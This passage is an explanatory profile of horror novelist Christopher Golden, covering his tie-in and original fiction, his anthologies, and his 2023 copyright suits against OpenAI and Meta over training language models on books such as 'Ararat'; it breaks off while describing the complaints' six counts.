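# Christopher Golden: horror and fantasy novelist, and plaintiff against OpenAI and Meta

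## Who is Christopher Golden, and how did he make a living from genre fiction?

Christopher Golden (born 1967) is an American novelist, comics writer and anthology editor from Massachusetts. He works mostly in horror and fantasy, and has made his living as a full-time writer since 1992. On 7 July 2023 he, the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Richard Kadrey sued OpenAI and Meta, alleging that the companies had trained their large language models on the plaintiffs' books without permission. These models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word, which lets them write and answer questions. Novelists bring cases like this because developers want long stretches of good prose for training. The *Silverman v. OpenAI complaint* (2023) calls books "a key ingredient in training datasets". A copyright suit needs a plaintiff who owns a copyright, and Golden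 does not own everything he has written. For years much of his work came from film studios and comics publishers, for whom he wrote about characters they owned.

Golden grew up on Stephen King, Marvel's *The Tomb of Dracula* and the television series *Kolchak: The Night Stalker*. At Tufts University, near Boston, he took semester after semester of creative writing. He recalled in Tufts Now's *Let's Talk Vampires and Aliens* (2018) that his classmates wanted to write about marching on Washington, while he wanted to write about zombies marching on Washington. He thinks the difference helped him. He told the children's author Cynthia Leitich Smith in 2008 that nobody else in the class cared for horror, so his stories had to succeed as stories.

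In his last year, in his dormitory room, he read *The Light at the End*, a vampire novel by John Skipp and Craig Spector. Its conversational tone convinced him that he could write a whole novel too, and he started one called *Shadow Time*. He told Simpson (2013), in *Christopher Golden*, that he "ripped off" the structure of the prologue to *The Light at the End*, which introduces a likeable character, lets the reader assume that this is the hero, and then kills the character horribly.

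Golden graduated in 1989 and went to New York as a journalist, where he worked at *Billboard*, the music trade magazine. His break came at a small writers' convention in Rhode Island that same year. There he met Lori Perkins, who became his agent, and Ginjer Buchanan, an editor at the publisher Berkley. Buchanan bought a non-fiction book first: *Cut! Horror Writers on Horror Film*, a collection of essays that Golden edited. It came out in 1992 and by his account won that year's Bram Stoker Award, the prize of the Horror Writers Association. (He gives Berkley as the publisher. SF Encyclopedia's *Golden, Christopher* lists a 1992 hardback from Borderlands Press in Baltimore, so there were probably two editions.)

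Also in 1992, Perkins sent Buchanan the first 125 pages of Golden's unfinished vampire novel, and Buchanan offered a two-book deal based on them. Golden, who was 25, quit *Billboard*, moved back to Massachusetts and has not had another job since.

People warned Golden that horror was dying, but he went ahead with his novel. Publishers had flooded the market after the genre's success, he told Kontis (2005) in *Genre Chick Interview*, until readers decided that a lot of horror was bad and "the bottom fell out". Berkley published the novel in 1994 as *Of Saints and Shadows*. Its hero, Peter Octavian, is a vampire, and its villains are priests in a secret group inside the Catholic Church that uses an ancient book to hunt vampires. Golden, who had twelve years of Catholic schooling, wanted to explain away the rules that popular culture took from *Dracula*. In The Lineup's *Christopher Golden*,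 he called it "really dumb" that a vampire who can rearrange its own molecules can only become a wolf, a rat or mist. The novelist Charlaine Harris later argued that many staples of urban fantasy, the genre that puts magic and monsters in modern cities, first appeared in this book. Golden likes the idea but doubts that anyone has checked it.

He then wrote two novels for teenagers in the mid-1990s at his agent's suggestion, and has called them "pretty formulaic". By then he had also found the kind of work he would do for much of the next decade.

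### How tie-in writing works

A tie-in novel is about characters that someone else owns, such as those of a television series. The owner licenses them to a publisher or book packager, which hires a writer. Golden's first commission came from Byron Preiss Multimedia, which had acquired the right to publish novels about Marvel characters. The company first offered him freelance work coordinating the series, but then gave the job to a staff editor, Keith R.A. DeCandido. Golden says in *From Daredevil to Buffy*, from the tie-in writers' own association, IAMTW, that the company apologised by letting him pick a hero from the list and write one of the books. He picked Daredevil.

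The owner of the characters approves the book, usually first as an outline and then as a manuscript. For *Daredevil: Predator's Smile* (1996), Golden followed the comics of the period and wrote an outline that included drug addiction, child pornography and children in danger. The *Daredevil* editor at Marvel approved it. By the time Golden had finished the manuscript, Marvel had changed its approval process and no longer allowed any of these subjects, so the book needed a massive rewrite. Perkins had put a clause in Golden's contract that spared him substantial changes beyond the approved outline, which put him in a much stronger position to ask for more money. Golden told Preiss he could either pay another writer and take Golden's name off the book, or pay Golden to rewrite it. Preiss paid Golden.

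Tie-in writers earn little because the property's owner takes its share first. The literary agent Richard Curtis explained in *All About Media Tie-Ins* (2008) that if a film looks like a hit, the publisher has to promise the studio so much that little remains for the writer, who gets either a modest advance and a royalty of 1 or 2 percent, or a flat fee. In IAMTW's *The Business of Novelization & Tie-Ins Part One*, DeCandido put the usual royalty, if there is one, at 1 to 3 percent of the cover price, compared with 6 to 8 percent for an original book.

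The 1997 paperback of Holder and Golden's Buffy novel *Halloween Rain* cost $3.99. At DeCandido's rates, hypothetical sales of 50,000 copies would bring in about $2,000 to $6,000 in royalties for a tie-in, compared with $12,000 to $16,000 for an original novel, and two authors would have to split the money. These are general rates, not the terms of Golden's contract. Tie-in writers therefore learn to live on their advances. In the same IAMTW discussion, the novelist Steve Perry called royalties "found money". Royalties also sometimes go unpaid. The Authors Guild's *DisneyMustPay Uncovers Additional Unpaid Writers Owed Royalties by Disney* lists *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* among the licensed properties on which writers had verifiably missed royalties or statements, though it does not mention Golden.

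When most of the money comes up front, a writer earns more by signing more contracts, so speed counts. That is one reason tie-ins have a reputation as hack work, which Golden partly rejects. He told Kontis that a tie-in is hack work if the writer dashes it off because it "doesn't mean anything", but not if the writer tries to make the characters real. He conceded to Waggoner (2024), in *Building a Theme*, an article first published in 2005, that tie-ins are easier to write "within certain parameters". He said in the same year that his original novels were "always going to be the heart and soul" of what he did.

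### Buffy, from *Halloween Rain* to *Slayers*

*Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, a television series about a teenage girl who fights vampires in a Californian town, began in March 1997. Golden and the novelist Nancy Holder had talked for years about writing something together. In *Interview with author Christopher Golden*, he told Flames (2005) that they spoke on the phone the morning after the first episode and agreed that Buffy was what they should write. Pocket Books held the rights to original Buffy novels and needed four for young adults in about four weeks.

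Golden and his co-author took three and a half weeks to write *Halloween Rain*, in which rain on Halloween brings a murderous scarecrow to life. In Nightmare Magazine's *Christopher Golden*, he calculated that 55,000 words over twenty-five days came to about 1,100 words a day each. In Howe's *Literary Slayer* (2013), which reprints an interview from 2000, he remembered 45,000 words, which would be 900 a day each. Either pace is brisk but not extraordinary for a professional writer.

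Pocket liked the book and bought more. *Blooded* and *Child of the Hunt*, the first Buffy novel for adults, both came out in 1998. Golden had to get each pitch, and later each finished manuscript, approved by Pocket, then by the studio, 20th Century Fox, and then by Mutant Enemy, which was the production company of the show's creator, Joss Whedon. The companies turned down some ideas, but he found that persistence or a little flexibility could revive them.

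The strictest rule was that every character had to end a novel where he or she began it, since the television writers could not be expected to take account of a paperback. Golden got around this by writing longer stories. In the Gatekeeper trilogy (1999), also written with Holder, Buffy and her friends defend a family of magicians, the Regniers, in a mythology that he and Holder invented for the books. Because the rule applied only to the end of the third volume, they could kill a main character in the second, which Golden told Howe "shook some fans up."

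He went further in the novels he wrote alone. *Spike & Dru: Pretty Maids All in a Row* (2000) follows two of the show's vampires in 1940 and has at least fifty speaking parts. Because Buffy and the rest of the regular cast don't appear, he could kill almost any character. *The Lost Slayer* (2001), a serial in four short volumes, jumps five years into the future of the series, and he found it quite a challenge to persuade Fox and Mutant Enemy to allow it. He counts these two among the tie-ins he is proudest of. More Buffy novels followed, including *Monster Island* (2003), written with Thomas Sniegoski, and *Dark Congress* (2007). Counting the episode guides and reference books, Nightmare Magazine put his total at seventeen or more.

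The novels led to Buffy comics, and the comics led to a collaboration with Amber Benson, who played the witch Tara on the show. A mutual friend set up a lunch in Los Angeles, and the two ended up writing *Willow & Tara* comics for Dark Horse. Rob Francis of the BBC saw that they worked well together and invited them to create an animated web series, *Ghosts of Albion*, about a brother and sister in early Victorian England who inherit the job of protecting the country from dark forces. The series ran to two hours in instalments and led to novels, starting with *Accursed* (2005), and a role-playing game. Tie-in work had led Golden and Benson to create characters of their own. In 2023 they returned to the Buffy characters, writing and directing *Slayers: A Buffyverse Story*, an audio drama for Audible, according to Simon & Schuster's *Christopher Golden*.

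He also did plenty of other licensed work. Readers still approach him at conventions about his *X-Men: Mutant Empire* trilogy (1996–97), and he campaigned to novelize Peter Jackson's *King Kong* (2005). The studio wanted soldiers in *Alien: River of Pain* (2014), so he put them in a part of the story where some fans were sure they didn't belong. He told IAMTW that Fox decides what counts as continuity and the writer goes along with it.

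By 2013 he was down to about one tie-in every two years and told Simpson that he no longer needed them. He weighed each offer against the book of his own he could write in the same months, and asked himself what he would have thought of it at fifteen. Years before, a publisher had wanted a *Star Trek* novel from him, but his only idea was too close to an existing episode, and he didn't pursue it. He also turned down several other offers before accepting a Justice League novel. He worked in several forms partly on purpose. In Open Book Society's *Exclusive Interview*, he said that a writer who does this has other work to fall back on when one form runs into trouble. In February 2018 he had a novel, a film novelization, a comic and an anthology under way.

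### Who owns a licensed book, and who can sue over it

Tie-in writers usually work for hire. The writer receives a payment and whoever commissioned the work gets the copyright, according to *Work-for-Hire in Short Fiction*, from the writers' association SFWA. The copyright owner can reprint the story, film it or order sequels, and the writer can do none of these.

Bookshare, an online library for people who cannot read ordinary print, lists Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation as the copyright holder of Golden and Holder's *Halloween Rain* (1997). It lists Golden as the copyright holder of *Ararat* (2017), his horror novel about an expedition to Noah's Ark. These are catalogue entries, not the notices printed in the books. The evidence for *Ararat* is firmer because an online excerpt ends with the line "Copyright © 2017 Christopher Golden", and Golden is the claimant on the US Copyright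 Office registration of 5 September 2017. The catalogue entry is the only evidence here for *Halloween Rain*, though it fits the way the trade works.

If a company copied both novels without permission, section 501(b) of the copyright statute, in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, would give the right to sue to the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right under a copyright". An exclusive right covers something only the copyright owner may do or allow, such as making copies, so an unauthorised copy wrongs the owner, whoever wrote the text. In *Wiley v. DRK Photo*, a photo agency claimed to have acquired the right to sue over certain pictures, but a federal appeals court refused to let it sue because it had never held an exclusive right in any of them.

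The word "beneficial" allows some authors without legal title to sue, typically those who signed it over in return for royalties and want to protect them. Someone who wrote for hire can hardly use that route, because the commissioner is legally the author from the start and the writer never had a title to sign over.

Golden can therefore sue over *Ararat*. The claim over *Halloween Rain* would almost certainly belong to Fox, which Disney has owned since 2019, even though Golden wrote about half the book. *Ararat* is accordingly the only book of his that the *Silverman v. OpenAI complaint* specifically accuses OpenAI of copying, and the *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2023) against Meta also uses it as the example of a copyright he owns. In the OpenAI case, his lawyers also asked to represent every person or company in the United States that owns the copyright in a work used for training.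 If OpenAI trained on *Halloween Rain*, that book would qualify Fox for the group, but not the book's two authors.

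## What did he write with Mike Mignola, and what did he write and edit on his own account?

One of Golden's longest partnerships began as another tie-in job, but this time one person, Mike Mignola, owned the characters, and Golden could phone him. Mignola had drawn comics for Marvel and DC for ten years before he created Hellboy, a demon who arrives on Earth in the 1940s and grows up to fight monsters for the Bureau for Paranormal Research and Defense. Hellboy looks like the devil, but Mignola hopes he talks "like a regular guy", as he put it in Nightmare Magazine's *Mike Mignola*.

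### Hellboy

Golden and Mignola met by phone when Golden interviewed Mignola for *Flux* magazine, around the time of the first Hellboy series. In CBR's *Golden Sails on "The Plague Ships"* (2010), Golden recalled suggesting that the comics carry short prose stories at the back, as Marvel's horror magazines had done in the 1970s, with himself as the writer. Mignola remembers Golden proposing that "someone should write a Hellboy novel", and understanding that Golden meant himself. Dark Horse published the result, *The Lost Army*, in 1997 with Mignola's illustrations. Golden followed it with *The Bones of Giants* (2001) and *The Dragon Pool* (2007). By 2010 he had also edited every Hellboy novel he hadn't written.

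Golden's Buffy novels had to leave every character unchanged at the end, but Mignola let him make lasting additions to Hellboy's story. *The Lost Army* introduced Anastasia Bransfield, Hellboy's first love, and Mignola told Golden over the years that if the comics ever reached that period, he wanted Golden to write it. They did, and Golden and Mignola's *Hellboy in Love: Obsidian*, in which Anastasia investigates a tomb on Crete, began in June 2026. Golden told James (2026) in *Christopher Golden Talks HELLBOY IN LOVE* that he no longer considers his own Hellboy novels canon, because some events changed as he moved them into the comics.

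Mignola also brought Golden into the films. While Mignola was working out ideas for a new *Hellboy* script, Golden offered offhand to help. Golden told Anderson (2017), in *Q&A*, that Mignola replied with something like "I was hoping you'd say that." Mignola told Wilding (2019), in *HELLBOY Creator Mike Mignola On His Contributions To The Script*, that they wrote a couple of drafts before the script went back to the screenwriter Andrew Cosby. He guessed that there had been "dozens and dozens" of versions. BFI's *Hellboy (2019)* lists Cosby as the only writer of the film, which came out in 2019. Golden and Mignola joined the next film, *Hellboy: The Crooked Man* (2024), earlier and wrote its original script, according to GamesRadar+.

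### *Baltimore*, *Joe Golem* and who did what

*Baltimore, or, The Steadfast Tin Soldier and the Vampire* (2007) started as a graphic novel that Mignola never found time to draw. Drawing it would have taken him away from Hellboy for a year. Golden kept asking about "that vampire thing", and eventually Mignola offered him the notes to write up as a novel.

In *Baltimore, or The Steadfast Tin Soldier and the Vampire*, Lord Henry Baltimore is a British officer in the First World War. Lying wounded among the dead in the Ardennes in 1914, he slashes the face of a giant bat that has come to feed on him. The bat is a vampire, and until then its kind had only scavenged the corpses of the war. It takes revenge on Baltimore's family, while a plague of vampires spreads across Europe and soldiers throw down their weapons and go home. Years later, three of Baltimore's friends wait for him in a London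 pub and tell one another the strange experiences that make them believe his story. Baltimore loses a leg, like the toy soldier in the Hans Christian Andersen tale that gave Mignola his subtitle. A reviewer in *Publishers Weekly* called the book a "haunting allegory on the nature of war".

Golden and Mignola both say that Mignola came up with about 85 percent of the plot. Mignola knew the whole story except for two gaps, and he asked Golden to fill each with a short story of his own. Golden wrote the prose, so Mignola's share of the whole work was well below 85 percent. Golden sent him a couple of chapters at a time, Mignola went through them closely, and they discussed them by phone. Golden gave way on some points and argued for others. Mignola's drawings were mostly portraits and small atmospheric pieces. He tried not to draw the monsters because, as a reader, he dislikes having an artist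 tell him what things look like.

*Joe Golem and the Drowning City* (2012) was closer to an equal partnership, which Mignola called fifty-fifty. Mignola thought he had the whole story, but when he wrote up his notes he found them "pretty blurry", so Golden supplied much of what ties the book together. The novel is set in a New York where earthquakes and a rising sea put Lower Manhattan under more than thirty feet of water in 1925. Molly McHugh works for a medium who really can reach the dead. A being from another dimension kills him, men in gas masks come after her, and Joe, a huge detective with no memory of his past and recurring dreams of killing witches, becomes her protector. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2012) found the book similar to Hellboy but "an awfully fun way to pass an afternoon".

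Mignola credits Golden with 99 percent of *Father Gaetano's Puppet Catechism*, a story about a priest who uses puppets to teach Bible lessons to orphans. Mignola believes his own name comes first on the cover only because it looked better there, and this makes him a little uncomfortable.

Both *Baltimore* and *Joe Golem* became comics, and Golden and Mignola invented the stories for the Baltimore series together. The novel skips most of the years that Baltimore spends hunting the vampire, which left plenty of room for new stories. Dark Horse began publishing *The Plague Ships*, with art by Ben Stenbeck, in August 2010, and later volumes, published until 2017, continued past the end of the novel. The Joe Golem comics ran from 2015 to 2019. *Lady Baltimore: The Witch Queens* was the first Baltimore spin-off, according to Forces of Geek's *FOG Chats With Christopher Golden About Lady Baltimore*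 (2021). Golden told Anderson that he valued the freedom of these projects, partly because Mignola's success gives him control of the finished product. By contrast, Golden had once reworked a whole Daredevil novel because Marvel changed its approval process.

Golden works with other writers too. He told CBR that writers work alone but that he is "not a solitary person", and that most of his collaborations began as jokes or brainstorming with friends. He and the British novelist Tim Lebbon wrote the four Hidden Cities novels (2008–11). With Charlaine Harris he wrote *Cemetery Girl*, a trilogy of graphic novels about a girl who wakes in a graveyard with no memory. Because Harris was so famous and busy, some readers assumed that Golden had done the writing. He denied this in an interview with The Lineup, saying that they each wrote scenes and revised the other's.

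### From *Strangewood* to *Ararat*

On his own, Golden has mostly written about ordinary people whose lives turn supernatural. In *Strangewood* (1999), a children's author's imaginary land turns out to be real, and its creatures take his son. Golden has said that the first half of *Straight on 'Til Morning* (2001) is almost entirely autobiographical, and that *The Boys Are Back in Town* (2004) draws heavily on his home town and high school years. He told Anderson that he enjoyed "painting something dark and full of magic over something real." In *Wildwood Road* (2005), a man follows a lost little girl to a house that doesn't stay in one place. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2005) wrote that the novel "may be Golden's best".

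*Snowblind* (2014) is about a Massachusetts town that loses several people in a blizzard. Twelve years later, another storm seems to bring them back. SF Encyclopedia classes the book as a tale of answered prayer, in which people get what they longed for and have to live with it, and calls the storm "almost planetary in its violence".

Three years later Golden published *Ararat* (2017), another novel about a group of people in the snow. The idea came from a file of notes that he keeps on his desk. He was fascinated by the apocryphal stories of Noah fighting demons, and asked archaeologists what a ship from that time could have looked like. ChatGPT's summary of the novel's plot later became part of his case against OpenAI.

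Adam Holzer and Meryam Karga are an engaged couple who write books about their adventures. They are working on their third when a guide calls with a rumour that an earthquake and avalanche have opened a cave high on Mount Ararat in Turkey, and that Noah's Ark may be inside. They put off their wedding and race rival ark-hunters up the mountain, since the first to arrive can claim the site. Inside the cave they find a three-level ship of ancient timber, with stalls for animals and quarters for people. They also find mummified human remains and a horned corpse in a coffin sealed with bitumen and covered in ancient writing.

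Ben Walker then joins the expedition with a United Nations observer and a Catholic priest, Father Cornelius. Walker says he comes from the National Science Foundation, but he works for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wants to know whether anybody could turn the find into a weapon. The team includes Muslims, Jews, Christians and people of no faith, who cannot agree on what the corpse is. One scholar wants to bury it again by blowing up the mountainside. People have nightmares, turn violent and start to disappear. A blizzard traps everyone in the cave, and it becomes clear that a demon is passing from body to body. In the last fifth of the book, the survivors try to escape down the mountain without taking the demon with them, and a twist at the end leaves room for a sequel.

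Most reviewers liked *Ararat*. Publishers Weekly called it an "exceptional supernatural thriller" and thought Golden had made familiar material feel fresh. Simms, in *'Ararat' by Christopher Golden*, reported repeated nightmares and guessed that it "just might be his best", a guess similar to the one Kirkus had made about *Wildwood Road*. Kirkus Reviews called *Ararat* a thriller "with an intellectual bent", probably inspired by *The Thing*, the film about a shape-changing creature among men in Antarctica. Vincent (2017), in *Ararat by Christopher Golden*, also thought of *The Thing*, and noticed that the men often take problems to Adam to avoid dealing with Meryam, who is in charge.

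Reviewers complained most often about the size of the cast. Holly Smith (2017), in the *Washington Independent Review of Books*, called it "bloated" and compared the minor characters to the unnamed crewmen who die in every episode of *Star Trek*. She thought the book smart and atmospheric but not "all that terrifying". The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books admired the novel and hoped for a sequel, but also found it hard to care when minor characters were in danger. This is an odd weakness in Golden, who had learned from *The Light at the End* to make readers like a character before killing him, but with so many people on the mountain he could do that for only a few.

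The harshest review was a blog post, Tzer Island's *Ararat by Christopher Golden* (2017). The reviewer found the book easy to read but thought that once the demon began hopping between bodies, the story became "too ridiculous to be frightening, and too predictable to be interesting." It didn't frighten Smith either, though Simms lost sleep. The book's likeness to *The Thing* is harder to dispute, and even its admirers didn't claim that Golden had invented a new kind of story.

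On 3 March 2018, in Providence, Rhode Island, the Horror Writers Association gave Golden's *Ararat* the Bram Stoker Award for best novel of 2017. *The 2017 Bram Stoker Awards Winners* (Horror Writers Association, 2018) shows that it beat *Sleeping Beauties*, by Stephen King and his son Owen, and novels by Josh Malerman, S.P. Miskowski and Steve Rasnic Tem.

Walker became the hero of a series, though he is not the hero of *Ararat*. In *The Pandora Room* (2019), he goes to Iraq, where archaeologists may have found the source of the Pandora myth. In *Red Hands* (2020), he goes to the fictional town of Jericho Falls, where a woman discovers that her touch kills.

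### The novels since 2022

Golden has published a horror novel every year since 2022. *Road of Bones* (2022) grew out of an article about the Kolyma Highway, a 1,200-mile road in Siberia built by Gulag prisoners. Between 100,000 and 200,000 of them may have died building it, and many of their bodies were left under the road. Golden told The Lineup that he was sure somebody would soon write "a really crappy horror story" about these dead rising up for revenge, and he wanted to write a different story first. His pitch was less than a page long, and his editor approved it the same day. In the book, a documentary producer goes to film the highway, meets a silent girl and has to flee spectral wolves.

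*All Hallows* (2023) takes place in Coventry, Massachusetts, on Halloween night in 1984. Four children in old-fashioned costumes beg the local children to protect them from someone called the Cunning Man, while the neighbourhood's marriages fall apart. In *The House of Last Resort* (2024), an American couple buy a cheap house in Sicily and learn what the Church once used it for. In *The Night Birds* (2025), witches pursue characters stranded on a half-sunken ship off the Texas coast.

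Golden told James that *Carry Me to My Grave* (2026) is his favourite of his novels. In 1956, a young Korean War veteran named Malcolm promises his dying mother that he will take her body from Indiana to Maine and bury her where she was born. He has until the second sunrise after her death, and he doesn't know why. As soon as she dies, ancient vampires across the country start digging out of the ground to stop him. They are feral animals with none of Dracula's manners, and Golden has avoided Bram Stoker's rules for vampires for more than thirty years. Lionsgate is developing a film of the novel with Francis Lawrence, who directed several of the *Hunger Games* films.

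### What an anthology editor does

Golden also edits anthologies of other people's stories. An anthology editor usually thinks of the theme, sells the idea to a publisher and finds the writers, then chooses the stories, asks for changes, decides the order and often writes an introduction. Under US law the editor can own a copyright in the selection and arrangement, but each author keeps the copyright in their story unless they sign it away. Golden's anthologies therefore add much less to the copyrights he owns than his novels do.

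The simplest way to fill such a book is to invite writers whose names will sell it. *The New Dead* (2010) collected zombie stories from such writers, including one by Joe Hill told as a teenager's Twitter posts. Nightmare Magazine counts the anthology among the books that brought Golden awards or nominations. The subtitle of *Seize the Night* (2015), *New Tales of Vampiric Terror*, emphasized terror after a decade of vampires as love interests.

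For *The Twisted Book of Shadows* (2019), Golden and the horror novelist James A. Moore read about 700 submissions without seeing the writers' names. They did this to give beginners the same chance as famous writers, since inviting contributors favours people the editor already knows. The book won a Shirley Jackson Award, a prize for horror, dark fantasy and psychological suspense.

*The End of the World as We Know It* (2025), which Golden edited with the novelist Brian Keene, was another project set in someone else's fictional world. It collects new stories based on Stephen King's 1978 novel *The Stand*, in which a man-made flu kills nearly everyone. King gave the necessary permission and wrote an introduction. Golden had grown up reading King's books, and seven years earlier had beaten him for the Bram Stoker Award.

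## How did he come to sue OpenAI and Meta, and what did he allege?

In late May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Golden asked his friend, the horror novelist Paul Tremblay, whether he wanted to join a class action against the company. Tremblay agreed "without really thinking about what that might entail". He told the story in Counter Craft's *Processing*, an interview about his novel *Dead But Dreaming of Electric Sheep*. If Tremblay remembers the date correctly, Golden was recruiting other plaintiffs about six weeks before he himself sued.

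Golden seems never to have publicly explained why he sued. His lawyers wrote and signed both complaints, which set out legal claims for a class of copyright owners and contain no personal statement from him.

Those lawyers were Joseph Saveri, who runs a class-action firm in San Francisco, and Matthew Butterick of Los Angeles. They had already sued over GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in November 2022, and over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney in January 2023. On their website for the authors' cases, they call generative AI "just human intelligence, repackaged and divorced from its creators". In a press release about Meta, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm (2023) described products that infringe authors' rights "under the guise of alleged 'artificial intelligence.'"

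Tremblay and the novelist Mona Awad sued OpenAI first, on 28 June 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) lists books including his *The Cabin at the End of the World* and her *Bunny*. On 7 July Golden, Silverman and Kadrey filed two more suits in the same federal court, *Silverman v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Awad withdrew from the first suit on 11 August. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Plaintiff Mona Awad* (2023) gives no reason, but she withdrew "without prejudice", so she could sue again.

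In September Michael Chabon and four other writers filed suits with the same six counts. Publishers Weekly called these suits "nearly identical" to the earlier ones. Brian Keene, Golden's co-editor and co-host on the podcast *Defenders Dialogue*, is also among the seven authors for whom Saveri and Butterick have sued AI developers.

All of these were proposed class actions. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which makes sense when thousands of people each have a claim too small to justify their own suit. But the named plaintiffs are suing only for themselves until a judge agrees that the group is large enough, that its members' claims depend on the same main questions, and that the named plaintiffs are typical and will represent the rest fairly.

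Golden's lawyers defined the proposed classes broadly enough that journalists and bloggers could belong to them as well as novelists. They estimated that the classes had "at least thousands" of members and said that only the companies knew the real number. They entered a demand of $1 billion on the cover sheet of the OpenAI suit.

### Why a language model needs books

To train a large language model, a developer collects text, copies it onto its own computers and splits it into words and parts of words. The model then predicts each piece from the ones before it. Given the words "Noah built an", an untrained model might rate "omelette" as likely as "ark". The training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "ark" slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can write fluent prose of its own. It doesn't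 keep a file of the books it trained on, but it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in the training text.

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint* (2023) against OpenAI describes the same process as a model copying the text and extracting "expressive information" from it. The word "expressive" matters because copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. If a model learned from *Ararat* only that the mountain is in Turkey, it would not have taken anything protected by Golden's copyright. The copy a developer makes before training starts is easier to challenge, because making copies is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

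OpenAI trained GPT-1, the first of its GPT models, on BookCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. It explained in a 2018 paper that the books contain "long stretches of contiguous text", from which a model can learn to connect passages that are far apart. In a novel, for example, a remark on page 20 may explain a death on page 200. Short web pages give a model little practice at making such connections. Saveri and Butterick also cite researchers at MIT and Cornell who ranked books among the training data that most improved a model's performance. In an email to the *Guardian*, which Literary Hub quoted, the two lawyers called books "the gold standard of idea storage for our species".

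The researchers who made BookCorpus took its contents from Smashwords, a site where readers can download self-published novels for free. Most of those novels were still under copyright. A developer that wanted hundreds of thousands of professionally edited books without paying for them could turn to a shadow library, a website such as Library Genesis, Z-Library or Bibliotik that offers copyrighted books without permission. People could download these libraries' collections in bulk by torrent, a method of sharing large files.

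### The evidence against OpenAI, and ChatGPT's account of *Ararat*

OpenAI had never published a list of the books it used, so the lawyers tried to infer their source from the size of the datasets. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI disclosed that 15 percent of the training data came from two "internet-based books corpora", which it called Books1 and Books2. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm calculated from the paper's figures that Books1 was about nine times as large as BookCorpus and Books2 about 42 times as large. If BookCorpus held 7,000 titles, Books1 would hold about 63,000 and Books2 about 294,000.

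Project Gutenberg, an online archive of books whose copyright has expired, had just over 60,000 titles at the time, and the lawyers concluded that it was the source of Books1. They argued that Books2 must include books from shadow libraries, because only those had ever offered close to 294,000 titles. They made this allegation "on information and belief", the usual phrase for a claim that plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove.

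The calculation assumes that the books in each collection are about equally long. Even if the total is correct, it doesn't show whether *Ararat* was one of the 294,000. The calculation also concerns GPT-3, while ChatGPT in July 2023 ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI had declined to describe GPT-4's training data. To connect Golden's novel with ChatGPT, the lawyers used evidence from ChatGPT itself.

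The plaintiffs attached ChatGPT's summaries of one book by each of them. For Silverman's memoir and Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, they included the prompts for a detailed summary of the beginning, then of the next part, and so on to the end. For *Ararat*, they included no prompt, only a single answer of about 600 words that breaks off in the middle of a sentence about "faith, fear". The lawyers explain in a note that ChatGPT itself stopped there.

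Much of ChatGPT's summary is right. It includes the characters Adam Holzer, Meryam Karga and Father Cornelius, as well as the earthquake, the cave, the horned corpse in its coffin, the blizzard and the demonic possession.

It did worse with Ben Walker of DARPA, calling him Walker Jennings and describing him as a CIA operative. It left out the race against rival ark-hunters, the survivors' descent and the final twist. In its version, Meryam banishes the demon with a relic Father Cornelius brought from the Vatican.

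The lawyers conceded that the summaries "get some details wrong", and attributed the errors to the way a model mixes material from many sources. They still maintained that ChatGPT could produce such summaries only if it had trained on the books. That claim is too strong, because by the end of 2017 online reviews of *Ararat* had already described the couple, the cave, the corpse and the storm. ChatGPT's worst errors were about the ending, which reviewers usually don't reveal. A model trained on reviews of the novel but not on the novel itself might well have produced a similar summary.

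But a model that had trained on the novel itself might make the same mistakes. One book among hundreds of thousands may change a model's numbers only slightly, and the model will fill the gaps with whatever usually happens in stories of that kind. A relic from the Vatican is a fair guess for a book with a demon and a priest in it. The mistakes therefore don't show whether the model trained on the novel.

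The summary of *Ararat* gets Walker's name wrong, so ChatGPT was probably not summarizing text that the user had pasted into the prompt. Thomson Reuters (2024) published a legal analysis that distinguishes summaries of pasted text from those ChatGPT writes without it. A summary of pasted text may be based entirely on the prompt, which makes it poor evidence of what was in the training data. The exhibit doesn't include the prompt for *Ararat*, so it can't rule out pasting by itself.

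A more demanding test would be to ask ChatGPT about details that no reviewer had mentioned. The thriller writer Douglas Preston, a plaintiff in a different suit against OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that ChatGPT had written a poem about one of his characters and knew "way more than it possibly could have gleaned from the internet". This is closer to the right evidence, though it still depends on Preston's sense of what the internet contains. OpenAI's own records would be better. To get them, Golden's side first had to keep the suit from being dismissed, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The summary of *Ararat* was enough to make the allegation of copying plausible, though it couldn't have proved it at trial.

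### The evidence against Meta

The people who assembled the training data for Meta's models had described it in print, so the lawyers did not need to query the models. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint* (2023) against Meta starts with the paper that introduced Llama, the company's family of large language models, in February 2023. Meta listed 85 gigabytes of books from two sources, Project Gutenberg and "the Books3 section of ThePile".

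The Pile is a large public dataset that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. EleutherAI's paper describes Books3 as 108 gigabytes of books derived from a copy of Bibliotik, the shadow library. The person who put Books3 together had said publicly that it represented "all of Bibliotik" and contained 196,640 books. The lawyers found many of their clients' titles in it and attached a list.

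This is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's summary, since each step relies on a statement by someone who built or used the data. But Meta gave 85 gigabytes as the total for both sources, less than the 108 gigabytes of Books3 alone, so it probably removed duplicates or other material before training. A novel's presence in Books3 therefore makes it very likely, but not quite certain, that Llama trained on it.

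Meta had also written that it chose data that was "publicly available, and compatible with open sourcing". Open sourcing means releasing work under a licence that lets others reuse it. Books3 was publicly available, but the lawyers answered that a copyrighted book is not ordinarily compatible with open sourcing until its owner agrees to such a licence, and Golden had not agreed to one.

### The six counts

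Golden and the others brought the same six legal claims against both companies. The first was direct copyright infringement. They alleged that the companies had copied the books to train their models, and that the models themselves were "derivative works". A derivative work is a new work made from an existing one, such as a translation or a film version, and making one requires the copyright owner's permission. The lawyers argued that the models qualified because they couldn't function without what they had extracted from the books.

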